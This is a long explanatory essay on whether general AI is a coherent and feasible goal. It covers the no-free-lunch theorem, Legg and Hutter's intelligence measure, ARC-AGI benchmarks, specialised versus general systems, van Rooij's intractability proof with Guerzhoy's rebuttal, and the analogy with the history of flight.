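| Point tested first | Chance of a 1, all eight arrangements | Chance of a 1, four non-decreasing arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Middle | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Last | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The no-free-lunch theorem treats every possible problem as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that the world has no structure to learn. People couldn't learn in such a world either. The theorem limits generality only to the extent that real problems lack structure.

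Wolpert and Macready caution that a method has to fit the particular structure the world has, and that it isn't enough for the world to have some structure. People who dismiss the theorem often miss this. In the example, a searcher who wrongly believed that the values never increase would test the first point and succeed only a quarter of the time.

Partial knowledge can still help, though. Suppose the searcher knows that the values are sorted but not in which direction. This adds 100 and 110 to the list, making six arrangements, and the first test finds a 1 in three of them, whichever position it checks. But testing both ends finds a 1 in five of the six, while testing one end and then the middle finds one in only four. A searcher who played many rounds in the same world would also soon notice which way the values ran. This requires assuming that later rounds resemble earlier ones. No theorem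 guarantees that, but people assume it whenever they learn from experience.

So much depends on whether different real problems share structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. Of the strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 digits shorter than itself. Nearly every dataset the theorem averages over is therefore noise, whereas real datasets compress well.

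In one experiment, researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into pictures and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The pictures showed nothing recognizable, but the networks still learned from them, and the researchers proved limits on most of the networks' error on new data. They also found that GPT-3 assigns much higher probability to simple sequences of numbers than to complex ones, and that language models do this to some extent even before training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns, and real data contain many of them.

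This is good evidence that one kind of network can learn in many fields, but not that it will be the best in each. Other researchers have found that methods designed for tabular data often beat neural networks on it. A specialist may still have an advantage, but we can't work out its size from the theorem.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose that learning any one of 1,000 tasks takes 100 units of energy, and that 90 of those units go to things all the tasks share, such as understanding instructions. Training 1,000 specialists takes 100,000 units, while training one system on everything takes 90 + 1,000 × 10, or 10,090. The general system is therefore the better choice for someone who cares about all 1,000 tasks, though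 someone who cares about only one may still do better to use all 10,090 units on it.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks can help each other, but warn that they can also interfere, so that improving a network at one makes it worse at another. They point out that many large models deal with this by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. They count this as a success for specialisation, but it is equally a success for general systems, since the result is still one system that does many things.

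### Hassabis and Musk on general and universal intelligence

The argument became a public quarrel in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

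Hassabis distinguishes a general intelligence from a universal one, which would do well at every possible problem. He accepts that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any practical system to specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if its design lets it learn anything a computer could compute, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and large AI models both roughly qualify. He also finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, and that brains evolved for hunting and gathering can play it as well as Carlsen does.

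Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true of any physical system. Consider yes-or-no questions about a string of 300 binary digits. There are 2³⁰⁰ such strings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and most ways of assigning answers to them have no pattern, so recording one requires listing every answer. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no physical object could store even one typical assignment. Failing to learn one is hardly a defect of human beings, and nobody would have any use for it.

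Hassabis's test has the opposite problem of being too easy to pass. A home computer from the 1980s can run any program, given enough time and memory, but nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. In practice, the important measure is how many useful problems a system can learn to solve in a reasonable time, and neither the count of all possible functions nor the theory of ideal computers helps much in measuring that.

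LeCun's argument is stronger when he names particular things that people do badly, such as planning routes, solving equations and playing chess. These problems have plenty of structure, and solving them is useful. But people get around many such weaknesses by making tools. We are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers, so we built calculators. If a person with a calculator counts as able to multiply, people are much more general than Carlsen's results against computers suggest. By the same standard, an AI agent that can run a chess program should count as able to play chess.

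### Legg and Hutter's formula

Hassabis borrowed the term "universal intelligence" from a definition that his colleague Shane Legg had published years before. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced many informal definitions to the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then made this mathematical:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

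Here π is the agent (anything that observes and acts) and μ is an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or a simulated world. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, between 0 and 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight 2^(−K) halves with each extra digit. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, except those with unlimited rewards.

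An environment that takes 10 binary digits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 has a weight of about one in a billion. Doing well in many simple environments therefore counts for far more than mastering a single complicated one. A chess specialist such as Deep Blue gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

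Legg and Hutter's formula partly supports both sides. As they point out, it avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because it doesn't treat all environments as equally likely, so "more general" has a consistent meaning. But they also thought that much of the human brain was quite specialised for handling our senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, all of which is compatible with LeCun's view.

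Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible, since no finite machine can do well in every environment. This objection applies only if a perfect score is required. The perfect agent, which Hutter named AIXI, is impossible to compute, but a system can score higher than a chess program without being perfect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI on this scale at roughly the level of a median person, superintelligence far above that, and AIXI at the end as a theoretical limit.

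The weights are harder to defend. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Almost everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A preference for simple explanations doesn't obviously justify giving so much more weight to success in simple worlds. A hospital ward takes a very long program to describe, so being an excellent doctor adds almost nothing to the score.

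The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the language was simple. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer can run will score close to the maximum if the language is contrived to suit it. So the ranking depends on choosing a sensible language, and nobody has a precise account of what makes one sensible. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness chose one language, built a rough practical version of the test, and used it to compare several learning programs.

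### Chollet's alternative

Chollet measures a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns, not how much reward it collects. For each task in a chosen range, the system gets credit for the skill it reaches and for how far the task goes beyond what it already knew. That credit is divided by the built-in knowledge and experience the system used, and the results are averaged over the range.

Suppose two players start with similar knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000. The first has learned far more efficiently.

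The no-free-lunch theorem does not undermine Chollet's definition of intelligence, because he agrees that every learner needs some built-in assumptions, and his definition accounts for them. He also agrees with LeCun that people are general only in a limited sense. He wants tests to use basic knowledge of the kinds people are born with, so that comparisons between people and machines are fair. Goldfeder and colleagues largely agree with Chollet about what to measure. They say that SAI is closest to his definition, but they refuse to call it general and don't want human performance as the yardstick.

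The practical difficulty is choosing the tasks. Aguilera Briones warns that Chollet's test may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and puts a system in simple games without telling it the rules or the aim. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a level's score is calculated by dividing the number of actions a good human beginner needed by the number the AI needed and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

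Every leading model at first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, though only with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). These gains are too large to dismiss, but some of them have little to do with learning ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tripling an older model's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its records when they grew too long.

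Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less. It did well on games with familiar mechanics but worse than the previous model on games that combined rules in unusual ways. Chollet's definition counts such practice as experience, which belongs in the denominator. The benchmark counts only the actions a system takes during the test, so a system could score very well after a lot of practice and still be an inefficient learner by the definition that inspired the test.

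### Do specialised systems do better?

The advice to specialise is partly a prediction that a system built for one task will beat a general system at that task. This prediction is easier to test than claims about what intelligence is, and the results so far are mixed.

| Task | Specialised system | More general system | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024: 28 points out of 42 | Language models from OpenAI and Google, 2025: 35 out of 42 | General |
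| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2024 problems | o1-ioi, with strategies designed for the contest: 213 points out of 600 | OpenAI's o3, without them: about 396 | General |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold | Language models | Specialised |
| Weather forecasting | Networks trained on weather records | Language models | Specialised |
| Chess | Stockfish | Language models | Specialised, by a wide margin |

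In 2024, two DeepMind mathematics systems solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, whereas students get nine hours in total. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google solved five of six, working in ordinary English and within the students' time limit. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different and Google had prepared its model with worked solutions and advice about olympiad problems.

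The programming contest is a cleaner test because both systems faced the same problems. OpenAI had trained o1-ioi for the contest and designed a procedure for choosing which of its many attempted programs to submit. The later model o3 had no such procedure and scored nearly twice as high. o3 was also a stronger model, so the result doesn't show that specialising was useless. But specialising helped less than waiting for the next general model.

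DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on decades of weather records, could make a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested. A chatbot wouldn't be expected to match that by reading about weather, because text contains very little of the data involved, such as temperatures and wind speeds on a grid. Text also contains few of the atomic positions used to predict protein structures. In both fields, scientists can score predictions clearly by comparing them with measured structures or the actual weather.

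Even in these fields, developers have gained by making specialised systems broader. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, has less protein-specific machinery, also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, and beat many of the tools built for those problems. Microsoft trained its Aurora model on over a million hours of varied weather and climate data, after which it needed only some extra training to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms.

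Narrowly engineered systems can also fail abruptly outside their range. In tests on ARC-AGI-3, an older Claude model scored 97.1% on one game with the help of software that people had written for it, but the same setup scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. Specialized systems can be cheap, however. Faisal reports that a small team, Tufa Labs, won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in September, though the conditions were different.

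Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to biology, where an animal adapted to many habitats is rarely the best adapted to any one of them. This is a reasonable analogy for performance on a fixed task, but not for cost. A company can train a general model once and run millions of copies in different jobs, whereas an animal can't be in two places at once. Specialists don't always do better in nature either. Pandas eat almost nothing but bamboo and struggle when it disappears, while rats do well nearly everywhere.

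Someone who wants a protein structure doesn't have to choose between a specialised system and a general one. A general agent can run AlphaFold as a biologist does, then read the result and plan the next experiment. The advice to specialise is good for predicting protein structures, but it is weak evidence that AGI is the wrong goal, because deciding which protein to study and building the specialised tool require general abilities.

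### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

The best-known historical argument for generality is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that, over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" had won in the end by a large margin. In his account, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a system, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then slowed, and a simpler method that could use much more computing power overtook theirs.

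In chess, researchers who tried to capture how masters think lost out to Deep Blue, which relied on enormous searches. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Much the same happened later in Go and computer vision. Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, keep improving, while human knowledge of the subject grows much more slowly.

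Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had not stopped designing things. The most successful vision networks, for instance, have a built-in assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. In chess, DeepMind showed in 2018 that AlphaZero, a single learning method given no human strategy, could beat a version of Stockfish, which contained decades of expert work. Stockfish's developers then made it stronger by adding a small neural network to its specialised search. So human design can still be valuable when combined with learning.

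Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with Sutton. They argue that future engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but that the system will still do better if it trains only on proteins. They are right to distinguish the method from the system, because a general method can produce a very narrow system. AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess, Go and shogi, but each trained copy played just one of them. Sutton's examples support general methods, but most of them aren't evidence about whether one system should do everything.

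Language models provide the evidence that his examples lack. In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg trained its own language model on text that was about half financial documents. GPT-4, which had no special focus on finance, soon did better on several of the same financial tests. In language, at least, training on a broad range of text with a lot of computation worked better than focusing on the relevant subject with less.

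Sutton himself doesn't think that language models are the right way forward. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He argued that they can't judge whether an action turned out well, because they have no goals of their own, and that they don't go on learning while people use them. He suggested that language models could become the next example of his bitter lesson, because they depend heavily on human knowledge, and systems that learn directly from experience may eventually overtake them.

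Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for a system that learns from experience. Developers have since gone a long way in that direction with reinforcement learning, which gives a model goals, at least during training. Sutton's point about continued learning has held up better, because developers still usually fix a model's parameters before release. He would instead build a learner that never stops learning from experience. LeCun prefers different methods but also wants machines that can keep learning new skills quickly, so he and Sutton disagree mainly about how to build a general learner.

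## Whether learning general intelligence is computationally feasible

Sutton and LeCun both assume that engineers can build a general learner. But Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of computation, whatever method engineers use. Their argument is a theorem rather than an analogy, so other people can check each step. The steps seem correct, but they prove something about learning arbitrary behaviour, which is much harder than learning human behaviour.

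### What makes a problem intractable

Suppose a lock has a row of on-off switches and only one setting opens it. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. The table compares a computer that tries every setting, at a billion per second, with one that uses a method needing only n³ steps for n switches.

| Switches | Trying every setting | Taking n³ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | 0.03 milliseconds |
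| 60 | 37 years | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 90 | 39 billion years | 0.7 milliseconds |

Buying a computer a million times faster would let the first method handle only 20 more switches in the same time.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a fast method can solve it, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. NP is a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Thousands of problems are NP-hard, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

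### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples of what people do in different situations as time allows, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The paper also grants that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists and Ingenia only has to find one.

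To make this exact, the paper represents each situation s as a string of n binary digits. Out of all possible behaviours B, some set B_s counts as human-like in situation s. Ingenia must produce a program A, at most K digits long, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from the same source as the examples. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behavior would be human-like. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, but it can't shrink faster than one over some fixed power of n.

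Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, five of them are human-like in any situation, n is 1,000, and the margin is 1/n². A random choice is right 5% of the time, so Ingenia's program has to be right 5.0001% of the time. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

The difficulty is the number of candidate programs, not a shortage of data. Suppose there are only two behaviours, one of them right in each situation, and K is 1,000. A program that does no better than guessing has a 1 in 2¹¹⁰⁰ chance of fitting 1,100 examples, so almost certainly no such program would fit them all. Ingenia could therefore find a good program by testing every candidate on 1,100 examples, but there are more than 10³⁰⁰ of them. The theorem is about whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search.

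### The proof, step by step

The proof is a reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem that is already known to be hard. Here the hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples of a string x, which has n digits, paired with a single digit y, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program of at most k digits always predicts y from x.
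- No program of at most k digits, however slow, beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which. If n is 1,000 and δ is 0.1, the permitted advantage over a coin toss is about 1 in 10¹⁵¹, too small to be useful in practice. *The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay, illustrates a similarly tiny advantage with a treasure hunter's box that answers "warmer" or "colder" but nearly always guesses at random.

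Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though it looks easy.

1. Suppose that some fast method, M, solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the only human-like behaviour in it, and set K equal to k. A random choice is now right half the time.
3. Run M on these examples many times, because any one run may fail.
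4. Test every program that M produces on new examples, and keep the best one.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, then in at least one of its runs M will almost certainly find a program that beats chance. If no program beats chance, testing on enough new examples makes it very unlikely that one will appear to by luck. Every step is fast, so M would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's result rules that out, so M can't exist.

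This procedure makes random choices and is occasionally wrong, so the proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The stronger assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is that even fast methods of this random kind can't solve every problem in NP. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes both assumptions as widely believed but unproved. Relying on NP ⊄ BPP is not much of a weakness, since most modern encryption would be breakable if it were false.

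### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like or human-level minds is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They argue that any system engineers build in the next few decades will therefore be a "decoy", which may look like a mind in easy tests but goes badly wrong in careful ones. They apply the same conclusion to language, reasoning and other large parts of the mind, because if engineers could feasibly model each part and then put the parts together, they could feasibly model the whole, which would contradict the theorem.

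They still defend AI as a way of studying the mind, but they reject "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. Psychologists can use ideas from computer science without building anything. For example, if a theory implies that people solve an intractable problem whenever they recognise a face, the theory needs revising, because people recognise faces quickly.

Copying behaviour can also be a poor way to explain it. Two programs may produce identical sorted lists even though one repeatedly swaps neighbours and the other inserts each item in its proper place. The same problem arose with the pigeons that picked out photographs of people. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful with language models, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

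Some of the same researchers had already proved that explaining minds is hard. Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes their 2021 theorems, which concern finding a function or algorithm that fits a set of observations. This is NP-hard if the explanation has a maximum length and uncomputable if it doesn't, even when the mind works quickly. But building something may be easier than explaining it. *Automating the practice of science* (2025) points out that language models produce coherent text although nobody fully understands how people do so.

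### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that Ingenia's method is supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof runs it on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, and need have nothing to do with people. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless on those examples, and then there would be no contradiction.

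The paper's appendix closes this gap by requiring the method to work whatever the source of the examples. The proof is then valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every behaviour that a fast program can produce. Computer scientists have believed this since the 1980s. An encryption program, for instance, runs in a fraction of a second, but someone without the key can't feasibly learn to predict its next output from its past inputs and outputs. Nobody has shown that human behaviour in general is this hard to learn.

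Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that no feasible method can learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would also imply that no feasible method can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A problem can be intractable in general even when the cases people care about are easy. SAT is the problem of setting letters to true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. It is NP-hard, but a fast method exists if every condition has only two parts. Once A is false, "A or B" forces B to be true, so each choice settles others and the computer rarely has to guess. With three parts, a false A still leaves a choice between the other two, and the choices multiply.

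Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learner whose built-in assumptions suit that structure can succeed where a blind search would fail, as the networks that learned ImageNet did. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out either, because it also covers problems with no structure. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij presented the theorem in a talk as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That is much weaker than the published claim, since every successful learning method makes such assumptions.

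### Attempts to repair the proof

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that they considered only behaviour that a fast program can generate, not completely arbitrary behaviour. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has treated this restriction as important. But it still allows both encrypted text and strings of symbols that no person would ever produce.

A better answer might be that people can follow almost any set of instructions with pen and paper. A patient person could encrypt messages by hand, so human behaviour includes some things that nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become easier if the examples include the person's written working. If the examples leave out the secret key, other people can't predict the result either, and no sensible definition of AGI requires a machine to do so. The theorem's low bar also weakens this answer, because a program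 that fails on all encrypted messages could still do much better than chance overall.

Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof. Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their conclusion. In another 2026 paper they again call AI systems decoys that can't realistically approximate the full range of human behaviour, and van Rooij told Radboud University that researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

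Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. They are right that something can be possible in principle but infeasible in practice, but their theorem doesn't show that this is true of AGI.

### What the proof would imply about existing systems

If the theorem applied to human behaviour, today's language models should do no better than chance at producing it. A random string of letters is almost never an acceptable reply, so a model that replied sensibly to one question in a thousand would beat chance, and current models do far better than that.

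Van Rooij and colleagues answer that such systems are still wrong in exponentially many situations. That may be true, but they could also be right nearly all the time. If 100 binary digits describe each situation, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, and a system that is right in 99% of them is wrong in about 10²⁸.

They have better evidence in studies where AI systems seem human-like until researchers test them more carefully. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which models made no mistakes on new examples from the same source as their training data, and did no better than chance on examples from another source. Such failures are a serious problem for anyone who wants a reliable system, but the theorem doesn't predict them, because Ingenia's program only has to do well on the original source, where those models were perfect.

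Someone could still defend the theorem by saying that it concerns growth, so a system may do well on short situations and fail on much longer ones. But the theorem doesn't establish how long a situation must be before the computation becomes infeasible. People have limited memories and lifespans, so a difficulty that begins only with situations longer than any person could handle would not prevent AGI.

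### Whether it would rule out human learning

Children learn to behave like people in about twenty years, which would be impossible if no feasible process could learn human behaviour. They inherit brains that are well suited to the task, but the theorem is supposed to cover every learning method, including one that starts with assumptions as good as a child's. If it showed that a machine using such a method couldn't learn human behaviour, it would also show that children can't.

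Finding such good assumptions in the first place may be infeasible. Guerzhoy (2026) responds that physical processes on Earth produced human minds, so if producing them is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument is weaker than it looks, because intractability is about how the required computation grows as problems get larger, and evolution solved the problem at only one size. Since nobody can repeat a search on evolution's scale, its success is evidence that suitable assumptions exist, but not that engineers can find them with a practical amount of computation.

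Children also learn by asking questions and trying things to see what happens, which can make learning much easier. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied how to learn finite-state machines, simple devices such as turnstiles that are always in one of a fixed number of states. She proved that a learner can work out such a machine quickly if it can choose its own inputs and receives a counterexample to each wrong guess. Doing so from random examples alone is believed to be infeasible. Ingenia's formal problem provides only examples, so it leaves out much of what AI systems now get from reinforcement learning and running code.

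Intractable problems remain, and Pebblebed, an investment firm's blog, argues that they will limit AI systems as they do people. A machine that can't break strong encryption could still do nearly every intellectual task a person can, since people can't break it either.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make an impossibility argument that doesn't use computational complexity. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, emphasising that people act in open-ended environments where past averages aren't a reliable guide to the future. Unlike the 2024 proof, this argument at least makes a claim about human beings. But people cope with such environments without predicting them accurately, so it isn't clear why a machine would need to. Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising benchmark scores, partly because models may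 have seen the questions during training, but having seen the questions can't explain this year's proofs of open problems.

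## The comparison with flight, and the case against imitating people

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers can't feasibly build a machine that behaves like a person. An older objection is that they shouldn't want to. People often illustrate it with aeroplanes, which fly higher and faster than any bird without flapping. But supporters of AGI also use the comparison with flight, because birds were evidence that flight was possible long before anyone built a flying machine.

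### Beaks and feathers

In 1995 two AI researchers, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, told a conference that their field should give up the Turing test as a goal. Their paper, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, points out that a machine can pass only by hiding whatever it does better than people. The winning program in one contest sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced to correct it at human speed. Some judges there mistook a real woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

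Hayes and Ford saw little use for a machine that could pass for a person, since there is no shortage of people. They thought the best programs were often valuable because they were unlike us, and compared disguising one as a person to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

They argue that for centuries people understood artificial flight as flying like a bird, which made sense while nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. Engineers made progress when they set themselves separate problems, such as lift, stability and steering, and solved each by any means that worked. No aircraft can land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea, so every aircraft would fail a Turing test for flight.

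In the introduction to their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the comparison more briefly. They write that the Wright brothers and others succeeded when they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They add that aeronautical engineers don't aim to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that "they can fool even other pigeons".

### What engineers learned from birds

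Much of the history fits the comparison. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, early designers built machines with flapping wings because they thought one mechanism should both hold a machine up and drive it forward, as a bird's wings do. The English landowner George Cayley realised that these were separate jobs, an insight that the Royal Aeronautical Society's *George Cayley* dates to 1799.

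In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), Cayley imagined a man and machine weighing 200 pounds, held up by a 200-square-foot sail that is tilted up six degrees and moving forward at 35 feet per second. The air pushes at right angles to the sail, so nearly all of the push is upward and only 200 × tan 6°, or about 21 pounds, is backward. An engine that can overcome those 21 pounds, plus the air resistance of the rest of the machine, will keep the 200 pounds in the air without flapping.

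But Cayley worked out some of this by studying birds. He weighed and measured many of them, and found that a rook has about a square foot of wing per pound of body weight. The rook's wings gave more support than experiments on flat plates had led him to expect, and he suspected their curve was the reason. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, later spent nearly twenty years measuring the lift of artificial bird wings, especially storks', as *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020) describes. He then built gliders that could carry a person. Hayes and Ford claim that the idea of the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, was "not discovered in nature", which is hard to reconcile with Cayley's and Lilienthal's studies of birds.

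The Wrights relied on Lilienthal's tables for their 1901 glider, and it performed poorly. So they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box six feet long and tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months, including models of Lilienthal's bird-like wings, according to the National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901*. To their surprise, Lilienthal's tables were largely correct, the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports, although the curve of his wings was inefficient and they improved on it. The main error was in Smeaton's coefficient, the k in an old formula for air pressure on a flat surface:

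pressure = k × speed²

Pressure is in pounds per square foot and speed is in miles per hour. According to NASA, engineers had accepted a value of 0.005, the Wrights arrived at 0.0033, and the modern figure is 0.00326. A designer who used 0.005 would expect about 50% more lift than the wing produced. Cayley's own measurements, published more than ninety years earlier, give about 0.0039. So the Wrights got a bad number from other engineers, while the data from bird-shaped wings proved fairly accurate.

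Birds may also have taught the Wrights how to keep a machine level. In a May 1900 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1900) wrote that buzzards seem to recover from gusts by twisting their wing tips in opposite directions, and that he planned to use the same principle. Orville later denied that they had learned anything original from birds. He compared learning from them to learning magic from a magician, because you notice the trick only once you know what to look for.

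Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, leaves the matter open, but Wilbur's letter is probably better evidence than a recollection from years later. Wilbur didn't learn how to build the mechanism from observation, though. Callander recounts that he found it by accident while twisting a cardboard box in his bicycle shop. Modern aircraft still turn by giving one wing more lift than the other (Smithsonian Magazine, 2020).

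Engineers did badly when they tried to build an artificial bird, and much better when they measured what birds did and asked which parts of that they needed. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* argues that even unconscious copying held back aircraft design, so engineers had to make a deliberate effort to avoid it.

### Birds as proof that flight was possible

Birds also showed that something heavier than air could fly. Supporters of AGI make the same argument about brains. If one physical object can think, engineers can presumably build another. Ford later compared attitudes to the two technologies in the abstract of a talk (Ford, 2019). People thought flight was impossible and later thought it was a great danger, and he saw attitudes to AI change in the same way in only about a decade.

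In a 2021 essay called "Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI", the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used flight to answer people who think the brain is too complicated, mysterious and efficient for engineers to match soon. Someone in 1900 could have said the same about birds, but the Wrights succeeded without understanding or matching most of what a bird does.

This is a good argument that AGI is possible but a weak one about when it will arrive. By 1809 Cayley had seen birds fly, understood lift and thrust, and suggested two kinds of light engine. He expected air travel to become a general convenience "soon", and the Wrights' first powered flight came 94 years later. Kokotajlo's reply is that flight was mostly waiting for engines with enough power for their weight, and that the equivalent for AI is computing power. But the Wrights also had to solve control, which a better engine would not have given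 them. (Rodney Brooks's comparison of AI with aviation is about whether improving aeroplanes could ever get anyone to the moon, which is a separate question.)

### Copying people and matching their range

When people use the flight analogy to argue against imitating humans, it passes Bartha's test, which requires an analogy to identify what caused the outcome in the case it draws on. Copying birds failed because birds are built for conditions aircraft don't face. A bird's wing has to provide both lift and thrust because an animal has muscles and can't grow a propeller. Human minds also have features that come from our bodies and history, such as a small working memory and a need for sleep. Engineers have no reason to reproduce these, or to make a machine seem human when it isn't.

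The analogy doesn't work against generality. Flying corresponds to doing a wide range of intellectual tasks, and flapping corresponds to doing them the way people do. Aeronautical engineers gave up flapping but not flying. Russell and Norvig's chapter likewise rejects imitation but still favors generality. It recommends building agents that act to get the best expected outcome, and praises this standard for being "completely general".

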